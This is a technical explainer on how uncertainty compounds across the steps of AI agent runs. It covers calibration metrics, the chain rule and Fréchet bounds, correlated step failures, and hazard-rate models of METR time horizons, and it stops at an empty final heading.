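# How uncertainty compounds and combines across the steps of an AI system's decisions

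## Steps, runs and what a confidence figure means

Uncertainty quantification, a field of statistics and machine learning, attaches probabilities or error ranges to a model's outputs. Most of its methods were developed for single predictions, such as the label for one photograph. Many AI systems now work through dozens or hundreds of steps, each relying on estimates from earlier ones. Their operators want to know how likely the whole job is to come out right and whether the next action should go ahead. To judge either, they have to combine many uncertain estimates, and for that they need to know what each number measures.

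### One booking

A travel-booking agent, for example, is a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) with access to a flight database and a payment service. On a Wednesday, a customer asks it for a cheap flight to London next Friday. The agent reads the request, searches the database, chooses a flight, pays and sends a confirmation. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar agent as its running example because a booking costs money and is hard to undo.

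Uncertainty enters at every stage of booking a ticket. A customer who asks for "next Friday" might mean a date two days away or nine. The agent may not know that the cheapest fare excludes a suitcase. A seat listed as available at 10:00 may be gone by 10:20. If the agent chose the wrong Friday at the start, the customer gets a useless ticket even if the search, the choice and the payment all go perfectly.

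*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources of such problems. Four appear in the booking: ambiguity in the task, missing knowledge, unreliable tools, and mistakes carried over from earlier steps. The fifth arises when several agents pass errors to one another. Each source in the booking needs a different remedy, and a single low confidence figure doesn't show which one fits. The agent should ask the customer about an ambiguous request, look up a missing fact, search again if a result is doubtful, and go back if it made a mistake earlier.

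Agents often misjudge whether a tool result has gone stale. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on conversations in which time had passed since the last tool call. They compared each model's decision about whether to call the tool again with human judgements. Guessing would score 50% on their measure. The best model scored a little over 55% without timestamps, and no model got past 65% with a timestamp on every message. Further training on such conversations greatly raised the scores of small open-weight models, so the weakness looks more like a gap in training than a fixed limit.

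A *step* is one decision or estimate in the sequence, such as a database query or a payment. A *run* is the whole sequence of steps and observations in a task; papers also call it a trajectory or an episode. *Step confidence* is the stated or computed probability that one step achieves its local goal. *Run confidence* is the stated or computed probability, at a given point, that the whole run will succeed. Just before paying, the agent might reasonably have a step confidence of 99% that the payment will go through but a run confidence of 60%, because it never settled which Friday the customer meant.

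The terms "step", "run" and "confidence" apply to three kinds of system. A perception stack, as in a self-driving car, is the software that turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and likely paths. Its steps are detections and tracker updates, many of them each second, and its uncertainty is often given as an error range in metres. A robot also moves, so a step may be a motor command, and a run is one attempt at a task such as fetching a glass. Oh and colleagues note that robots face uncertainty about what they sense, how objects will move and what people want, and that they can look again or ask before doing something irreversible. A language-model agent acts by writing text and calling tools. Its confidence figure may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or from asking the model for a percentage.

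### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the agent puts a 50% chance on a fare lookup returning the right fare. The airline's server might garble half of all replies at random, in which case the uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from chance in the world. Or the server might work fine, but the agent doesn't know whether the server expects the day or the month first. That uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from the system's lack of knowledge. Both produce the same figure for one lookup. Over ten lookups, the faulty server spoils about five, while a wrong guess about the date format can spoil all ten.

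*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck, where a neural network assigns each label a probability of 0.5. The network might do this because people disagree about the drawing, in which case one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's. Or it might have seen too few examples, in which case the first label determines the second. A forecast for a single label is the same in both cases, but a joint forecast for two labels differs. The paper proves that for some decisions, a system can forecast single outcomes well and still choose actions no better than random guesses.

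Ignorance therefore tends to persist, because the same gap in knowledge affects every step, while each step adds new random noise. For normally distributed errors, *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) writes σ² for the variance of an unknown mean and τ² for the variance of fresh noise, so the next observation has variance σ² + τ². For example, a robot's range sensor might have a fixed but unknown offset (standard deviation 3 cm) and fresh noise on every reading (4 cm). One reading has an error of √(9 + 16) = 5 cm. Averaging 16 readings cuts the noise to 1 cm but doesn't reduce the offset, so the total error is about 3.2 cm. A robot that treated the whole 5 cm as fresh noise would estimate the error at 5/√16 = 1.25 cm and be badly overconfident.

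In reliability engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can introduce dependence among random events. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* separates dependence between events from dependence between the estimates of their probabilities. The wrong Friday is an example of dependent events, because it ruins every step after it. A mistaken belief about how reliable the airline's server is would make the estimates dependent, because it would skew the step confidence of every lookup in the same direction, even if the server's faults were independent.

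Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition fails when "more data" means more of the same data. In his example, a hidden coin flip fixes the answer in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are pure noise. More of that data doesn't help, but a single observation from the first region gives the answer. Similarly, sixteen thousand more readings of unknown distances would leave the range sensor's 3 cm offset in place, while sixteen readings of a wall at a known distance would cut the uncertainty about the offset to roughly 1 cm. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples reduce and a part that only a different source of data reduces.

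Some researchers would drop the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that it carries too many meanings, and would start instead from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that agents blur the distinction, because an unreliable tool looks like chance at one step, but the agent can query it again. The two kinds are also hard to measure separately. A standard method looks for disagreement among several plausible models. If all of them give 50%, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric; if half give 0% and half give 100%, it counts as epistemic. A deployed language model is only one model, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the method counts its ignorance as chance. Despite these objections, the distinction keeps much of its value for a run, because what matters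 most is whether one unknown can affect several steps together.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely they match the actual success rate. If they are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the cases given 80% confidence succeed. *Discrimination* is how well they rank successes above failures.

Suppose the operators review 100 bookings. Just before payment, the agent gave 50 of them a run confidence of 0.9 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.6. The agent got 40 of the bookings at 0.9 right and 20 of those at 0.6. It was overconfident at both levels, but its figures were still informative, since the bookings at 0.9 succeeded twice as often.

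Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by its bin's share of the cases. Here the ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. The average over the 100 bookings is 0.225.

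AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. The 60 successes and 40 failures make 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 1,200 of them and ties in 1,000, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

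A forecaster who assigned a 0.6 probability of success to every booking would be perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 succeeded. But these forecasts would give the operators no reason to check one booking rather than another.

| Run confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as the agent gave it | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every booking | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
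| 0.8 or 0.4, after correction | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The lazy forecaster has a better ECE than the agent, but the agent has a slightly better Brier score, because the Brier score also rewards telling easy cases from hard ones. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy in 1973 expresses the agent's 0.225 as a calibration penalty of 0.025, minus 0.04 for separating the cases, plus 0.24 from the overall success rate. The last row of the table replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4, the frequencies that the operators observed. This fixes the calibration on these bookings without changing their ranking. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because relabelling a constant forecast cannot separate good bookings from bad.

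A model's stated confidence can be only slightly better than the lazy forecast at separating successes from failures. Oh and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, and it succeeded in 96.5% of runs. Assigning 96.5% confidence to every run would have been perfectly calibrated on that set but would have identified none of the failures. The model's own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

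These measures can mislead. ECE depends on how the confidence figures are binned. If 35 of the 50 bookings at 0.6 had succeeded instead of 20, two bins would give an ECE of 0.10, while one wide bin would give zero, because underconfidence at one level would cancel overconfidence at the other. A score can get a high AUROC partly by tracking the length of a run. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 agent runs and had people label every step. On GAIA, a set of research questions that call for web searches, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful runs 4.0, so a score that only fell with each step might separate them fairly well. Pooling confidence figures from all points in a run can also hide overconfidence that appears only late, so some researchers measure calibration at checkpoints during the run.

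### What counts as a correct step

To score run confidence, we only need to know whether the run succeeded, which is easy in the booking because we can check whether the customer has the right ticket. Scoring step confidence requires judging each step, and there are two conventions for doing that.

Under the local-goal convention, a step is correct if it did what it was meant to do, whereas under the survival convention it is correct if the run can still succeed afterward. Paying for a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday meets the local goal, since the payment went through, but the run can no longer succeed. Mistyping an airport code fails the local goal, but the run can still succeed if the agent notices and searches again.

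Local goals are easier to check during a run, and step confidence as defined above refers to them. But whether individual steps meet their local goals does not determine whether the run succeeds. Fan and colleagues drew their runs from five models, ranging from the small open-weight Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. On the τ²-bench tasks, 47% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 8% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate over whole runs but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before making more mistakes. Run confidence also can't be calculated by simply multiplying the local step probabilities, because the outcomes of different steps may depend on one another.

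Even local labels need a rule for steps that depend on an earlier mistake, such as a faultless search for the wrong Friday. Fan and colleagues label every such step wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with models that score the steps of a solution, avoids the problem by recording only where the first error occurs, on the ground that correctness becomes ambiguous afterwards.

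Labelling is also slow. For *AgentProcessBench*, two trained annotators read each run with reference solutions and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Three language models from 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) matched the final human labels only 67% to 72% of the time, so using a model of that generation instead would have changed many labels. This difficulty may be partly why Oh and colleagues, surveying 44 agent benchmarks, found only four with a label for every turn.

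The survival convention is attractive because under it a run succeeds exactly when every step passes. However, nobody can observe a step's label during the run. For example, whether a booking can still be saved after payment depends on the airline's refund rules, whether the customer can travel on another day, and much else that the agent has not yet seen. Lin and colleagues point out that estimating this label is the same problem as estimating run confidence.

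Researchers who work on mathematical reasoning get around this by stopping a solution after some step, letting the model finish it several times, and counting how often the answer is right. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three of five continuations succeed, so the step gets 0.6. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) calls this a soft label and contrasts it with a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds. If a model recovers from a certain bad step one time in ten, the soft label will average 0.1, but with eight continuations the hard label has a 57% chance of being 1. The hard label is a rough test of whether a correct answer can still be reached from the step, while the soft label estimates how likely this particular model is to reach it. The soft label is therefore a run confidence attached to a step.

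*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that the term "process reward model" covers both models that judge whether a step is correct and models that estimate whether the solution will end correctly, so a score of 0.8 in one paper may not be comparable with 0.8 in another. Sampling continuations also requires a situation that can be restarted, which is easy with a maths problem. A live ticket purchase can't be repeated eight times to compare the outcomes, so the continuations have to come from a simulator, which may accept mistakes that the real airline would not.

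## From step probabilities to the probability that a whole run succeeds

Suppose a run succeeds exactly when all its steps succeed, so no later step can repair a failure. Real agents often recover from their mistakes, but even without recovery, accurate probabilities for every step can lead to a badly wrong probability for the run.

### The chain rule

Suppose the booking agent has handled 100 requests. It got the date right in 80. It picked a suitable fare in 76 of those 80, but in only 4 of the 20 where it got the date wrong. Both steps succeeded in 76 requests, so a run consisting of only these two steps would have a 76% chance of success.

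Multiplication gives the same answer if we use the right numbers: 80% for the date, times 95% (76 out of 80) for the fare once the date is right. A *clean prefix* is the first part of a run when every step in it has succeeded. For a run of n steps, the chain rule of probability gives

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where R is the probability that the whole run succeeds and qₜ is the probability that step t succeeds given a clean prefix. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it is exact however the steps affect one another.

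A common shortcut is to multiply the unconditional probabilities pₜ instead, where pₜ is the probability that step t succeeds across all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. The agent picked a suitable fare in 80 of the 100 requests, so the shortcut gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is 12 points too low.

The shortcut is exact if pₜ equals qₜ at every step, meaning that success at all earlier steps makes the next step neither more nor less likely to succeed. Joint independence of the steps guarantees this, but pairwise independence does not. Suppose we flip two fair coins. Step 1 succeeds if the first lands heads, step 2 succeeds if the second lands heads, and step 3 succeeds if the two match. Any two of these steps are independent, but all three succeed with probability 1/4, while the shortcut gives 1/8.

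When each of n steps has the same success rate p, the shortcut becomes pⁿ, a formula that often appears in arguments about long tasks. At 99% per step, pⁿ first falls below one half at 69 steps.

### Twenty steps at 95%

If a run has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the steps are not independent, the same step rates allow the run's probability of success to be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

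Suppose that all 20 steps use one web service, which is down for the whole of one run in twenty. Each step then fails in 5% of runs, but these are the same runs for every step, so the whole run succeeds 95% of the time. Now suppose that an agent has to buy 20 items, has money for only 19, and leaves one out at random. It buys any given item in 95% of runs but never completes the list, so its success rate for the whole run is 0%.

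No arrangement can do better than 95%, because a run cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step. The lower limit comes from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here 20 possible failures at 5% each add up to 100%, so the bound leaves room for every run to fail. In general,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ R ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

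You can also derive the lower limit by adding one step at a time, as *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) does in its proof. Each new step with success rate p can lower the run's chance of success by at most 1 − p, so 20 steps with 95% success rates can lower it by at most 20 × 5 percentage points. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet or Boole–Fréchet bounds. They go back to George Boole in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet in 1935. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole--Frechet Bounds* (2025) was inspired partly by their use in assessing software reliability.

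Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the lower limit is zero whenever the average step rate is at most 1 − 1/n. For 20 steps that threshold is exactly 95%. More reliable steps leave much less room:

| Success rate of each of 20 steps | Lowest possible R | R if independent | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
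| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

In the bottom two rows, the figure calculated under independence is almost the worst case. If failures are rare enough, dependence between steps can raise a run's probability of success well above the product of the steps' success probabilities, but can lower it only slightly below that product.

Operators could narrow the range by recording how often steps succeed together, but the rates for pairs of steps don't determine the probability that the whole run succeeds. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three steps each succeed 60% of the time, and any two of them both succeed 46.5% of the time. The probability that all three succeed could still be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%. A Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence, gives 39.2%. If the true probability is 33.0%, collecting more data only narrows the model's confidence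 interval around the wrong number. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when a model overestimates in this way, its lower confidence limit will, with enough data, lie above the true probability almost every time.

Their alternative is to search all the joint distributions that fit the measured rates and report the lowest success probability among them. On data from a four-stage system, the rates for single stages and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%, and adding the rates for triples raised this minimum to 41.2%. An operator with a good sample of complete runs can instead count how many succeeded.

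### Two steps and a shared coin

For two steps, one extra number is enough. Let ρ be the correlation between success at step 1 and success at step 2. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 95% chance of success and are independent, both succeed with probability 90.25%. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.0475, which raises the probability to about 92.6%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 95%. Negative correlation can lower it only slightly, because by the union bound the probability is at least 90%, so the correlation cannot go below about −0.05.

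Lin and colleagues use a shared coin to prove that multiplying calibrated step confidences doesn't always give a calibrated result. The same problem arises if the booking agent has to look up two fares without knowing which of two date formats the server accepts. It gives each lookup a confidence of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, and multiplies to get 25% for the pair. If it uses the same format for both lookups, they succeed or fail together, so the true probability that both succeed is 50%. If it tries a different format on each, exactly one always fails, so the true probability is 0%. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can give the right answer for both.

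The 0% case depends on labelling each step by whether it met its local goal. Under the survival convention, a first lookup that works but guarantees the second will fail counts as a failure, so 50% would no longer be a calibrated confidence for the first lookup.

### Why clustered failures help

If the success rate of each step is held fixed, positive correlation between steps raises the chance that every step succeeds, because failures cluster in the same runs and more runs have none. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) mistakenly argue the reverse in *Beyond pass@1*. They reason that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so success on all steps should fall faster than the product of the step success rates. But an agent that stays confused mostly adds failures to runs that had already failed at its first error.

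*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures this kind of clustering in the reasoning of language models. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. If each step depended only on the one before it and the first step had the 3.1% rate, a 20-step run would be free of errors 53% of the time. Multiplying the overall success rates of the steps would give 51%. The difference is small because errors are rare, but it is in the direction predicted by the two-step formula.

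Long runs may still fail more often than short tasks suggest, for instance because later steps are harder. That is a change in the failure rates of individual steps, and it would happen even if the steps were independent. Positive correlation is instead dangerous in designs where a backup or second reviewer is supposed to catch an earlier failure.

### From two steps to many

Lin and colleagues extend the comparison to runs of any length. They start from the shortcut and replace each p with the matching q, one at a time. The first step has no prefix, so q₁ = p₁. For three steps, this gives

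q₁q₂q₃ − p₁p₂p₃ = q₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃ + q₁q₂(q₃ − p₃)

When we multiply out the right-hand side, the term q₁q₂p₃ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping identity. Each step contributes the gap between its q and p, multiplied by the probability that all earlier steps succeeded and by the success rates of the later steps. In the booking example, the fare step contributes 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.12, the 12 points that the shortcut missed.

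Dropping the scaling factors, which are never above 1, gives a simple bound: the shortcut's error is at most the sum of the gaps |qₖ − pₖ|. Lin and colleagues also work out the size of each gap:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and the event that every earlier step succeeds. Only ρ₂ is a correlation between two individual steps. For the fare, ρ₂ is 0.75, and the formula correctly gives 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.15.

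The bound weakens with length because clean prefixes become rare, which makes the last square root grow. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the probability of a clean prefix after 19 steps is only about 0.135, so a correlation of 0.13 at step 20 allows a gap of about 0.10. The identity, which is exact at any length, multiplies this gap by 0.135, giving 0.013. The bound drops that factor and counts the full 0.10. Over 20 steps, correlations of about 0.13 are enough to push the bound past 1, where it excludes nothing.

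### When the step confidences are wrong

A deployed agent doesn't have the true success rates, so it usually multiplies its stated confidences. This creates an error even when the steps are independent. Suppose that each of 20 independent steps succeeds 90% of the time, but the agent states 95% for each. It will report a run confidence of 36%, almost three times the true figure of 12%.

It's easy to blame such a result on "compounding errors" in general, but overconfidence and positive dependence have opposite effects. Writing c for the stated confidences, Lin and colleagues split the error as follows:

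∏c − R = (∏c − ∏p) − (R − ∏p)

The first bracket is the effect of misstated step confidences, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the effect of dependence. Suppose the 20 steps share some common causes, so that 30% of runs succeed instead of 12%. The agent's 36% is then only 6 points too high, because dependence has offset most of the overconfidence. If the operators then removed the common causes without changing the step rates, the agent's 36% would be 24 points too high.

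Confidences that vary from run to run can also capture some of the dependence. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with two steps that never fail, and half are hard, with two steps that each succeed half the time. Each step succeeds 75% of the time overall, so multiplying these averages gives 56%. An agent that can tell the tasks apart would report 100% on the easy ones and 25% on the hard ones, which averages to 62.5%, the true success rate. Multiplying works here because the agent's confidence in each step already reflects the task's difficulty, which is the only source of dependence between the steps.

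Lin and colleagues measured both effects with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. They built chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems from GSM8K or trivia from TriviaQA, and counted a chain as a success if the model got all four right. The model answered the four questions either in one conversation or in separate ones. Each condition had 150 chains.

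| Condition | Step accuracy | All four right | ECE of the product | Correlation of step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 0.782 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.089 |
| GSM8K, separate | 0.792 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA, shared | 0.740 | 0.293 | 0.361 | 0.001 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 0.730 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.019 |

The model typically stated a confidence between 0.90 and 0.98 for each answer, well above its accuracy. In the shared GSM8K condition, the product of its stated confidences averaged 0.840, but it got 0.420 of the chains right, so the product was 0.420 too high. The product of its true step accuracies was 0.372. Overconfidence therefore added 0.468 to the overestimate (0.840 − 0.372), and dependence between steps reduced it by 0.048 (0.420 − 0.372). One passage of the paper describes the 0.048 as a small part of the overestimate, but the identity in its appendix subtracts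 it.

A simple correction supports the same diagnosis. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that did not model dependence to summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum. It cut the ECE from 0.420 to 0.145 in the shared GSM8K condition and from 0.528 to 0.039 in the separate condition.

The evidence for dependence in these chains is weak. The correlation of 0.089 has a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.159. This was the only one of four intervals to exclude zero, and it was not corrected for testing four times. The design also made dependence unlikely, because no question used the answer to an earlier one.

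### Dependence in agent runs

When an agent acts in an environment, much more carries over from earlier steps to later ones. Lin and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by issuing text commands. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and alternated between written reasoning and actions. It made 512 runs over 134 games, about four per game, with a limit of 50 steps per run.

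ALFWorld comes with an expert planner that can work out how many actions remain from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not make the remaining plan longer. This gave them an exact label for every step, and they could compare the product of the step rates with the share of clean prefixes that they observed:

| Length of prefix | Product of step rates | Observed clean prefixes | Difference | Largest difference the bound allows |
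|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| 50 steps | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

The product is too low at both lengths, as positive dependence predicts. At 20 steps, it corresponds to an average success rate of about 96.5% per step, while the observed rate corresponds to about 97.7% per step when every earlier step has succeeded. This difference of little more than one percentage point per step grows to 13 points over the 20 steps. By step 50, the observed rate is about twice the product, and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

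Some of this dependence may come from mixing easy and hard games. Suppose steps succeed 99% of the time in half of all games and 91% of the time in the other half, for an average of 95%. Even if no error caused another, about 48% of 20-step prefixes would be clean, compared with 36% from multiplying the 95% average over 20 steps. To separate this effect from errors that lead to further errors, Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation between a step's success and a clean prefix among repeated attempts at the same game. The correlation fell from 0.079 to 0.035, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.067. This is weak evidence that errors lead to further errors under this label, and the figures in the table don't separate the two causes.

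The result also depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. When Lin and colleagues used a stricter label, which required each action to shorten the remaining plan, the within-game correlation rose to 0.395. They repeated the experiment over 416 runs with Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model. The correlation was 0.265 under the strict label but only 0.021 under the lenient one, with an interval that included zero.

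Larger models show a bigger gap on a different kind of task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models attempted each subtask alone and in linked chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, very close to the 95% example, so if subtasks failed independently, it would pass about 35% of the 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, excluding two groups of tasks in which no model passed the longest chain, the prediction assuming independence was 41.4% and the actual pass rate was 74.4%. For chains of two subtasks, the prediction and the result were almost identical, at about 84%.

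Those figures probably overstate the dependence. The grader for these chains checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work relies on, so an agent can pass without completing all 20. The median successful run made only 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues suggest that correlated competence also explains part of the gap, since a model that does well on the early part of a job tends to do well on the rest. They don't estimate how much each explanation contributes.

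The ALFWorld comparison avoids this problem because it scores every step, but its clean-prefix rates don't measure how often an agent finishes the chore. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51.4% of its runs, and some of those included a wrong step, because an agent that goes to the wrong cupboard can go back. The chain rule still gives the exact probability of a run with no wrong steps, but this equals the probability of finishing the chore only if a wrong step can never be repaired.

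## How the risk of failure changes as a run goes on

Two agents can have the same 36% chance of getting through 20 steps but tend to fail at different points. One may face the same small risk at every step, while the other fails mostly in the first five. The *hazard* at a step is the probability that a run fails there, given that it has not failed before. By the chain rule, the chance of reaching the end is the product of (1 − hazard) over all the steps.

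If the hazard falls during a run, a supervisor should trust an agent that has worked for an hour without failure more than one that has just started, but if it rises, the supervisor needs to check the agent more closely as time goes on. Success rates on tasks of different lengths suggest that the hazard falls, while studies of what happens inside runs mostly suggest that it rises.

### A half-life for agents

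The simplest assumption is a constant hazard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) fitted a constant hazard to results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can handle. METR's 170 tasks were mostly in software, and each had an estimate of how long it would take a person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR had found that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months.

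With a constant hazard per human minute, success falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In this model, the risk of failure is also constant over time, so an agent that has worked for five hours without failing is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just begun.

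The horizon for a success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5, where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by roughly ten. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length three to four years after the 50% horizon does.

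*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step lengthens the task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

A constant hazard did not fit people's results on METR's tasks. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks an hour and a half long, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of with each half-life, so the mismatch is much larger than he thought. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve combines people of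 different ability.

### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard model of survival times that adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as t grows, and when k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. Newer models had longer horizons but not a lower k. For people, a k of 0.37 predicts 22% success at 12 hours, which agrees with the data.

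METR uses a third curve, the logistic, with a slope β for each model:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

A slope of 1 roughly reproduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons. The failure rate per minute is then 1/(T₅₀ + t), which falls to half its initial value by t = T₅₀. So METR's curve also implies a falling failure rate in this case, although METR does not present it as a survival model.

The choice of curve greatly affects the horizon at high reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Under a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is 60 minutes × 0.0145, or about 52 seconds. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.0145 raised to the power 1/0.6, or about 0.00086, so the 99% horizon is only about 3 seconds.

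| Curve, with a 60-minute 50% horizon | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 36 seconds | 15 minutes | 20% |

I would not take the 3 seconds literally, and neither should anyone planning a deployment.

A Weibull shape parameter of about 0.82 would match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons better than 0.6 does, and it gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds. Ord reports that Hamilton's fitted Weibull curves give a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curves do, and that the logistic curves fit the data slightly better. Ord still leans towards the Weibull as more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

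Even the 50% horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model, at about 12 hours. It then refitted the curve as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon.

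METR tried about ten other curves, and the reasonable ones changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. On task families held out from the fitting, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as the original curve. The choice of tasks matters more. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the resulting confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 12-hour estimate to just over 7 hours.

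Failures on trivial tasks could also explain some of the falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of misreading any task at the outset, however short, and a constant hazard after that. Its hazard starts high and drops immediately, and it has no 99% horizon because it fails at least 2% of the time on even the shortest tasks.

### Long tasks and late steps

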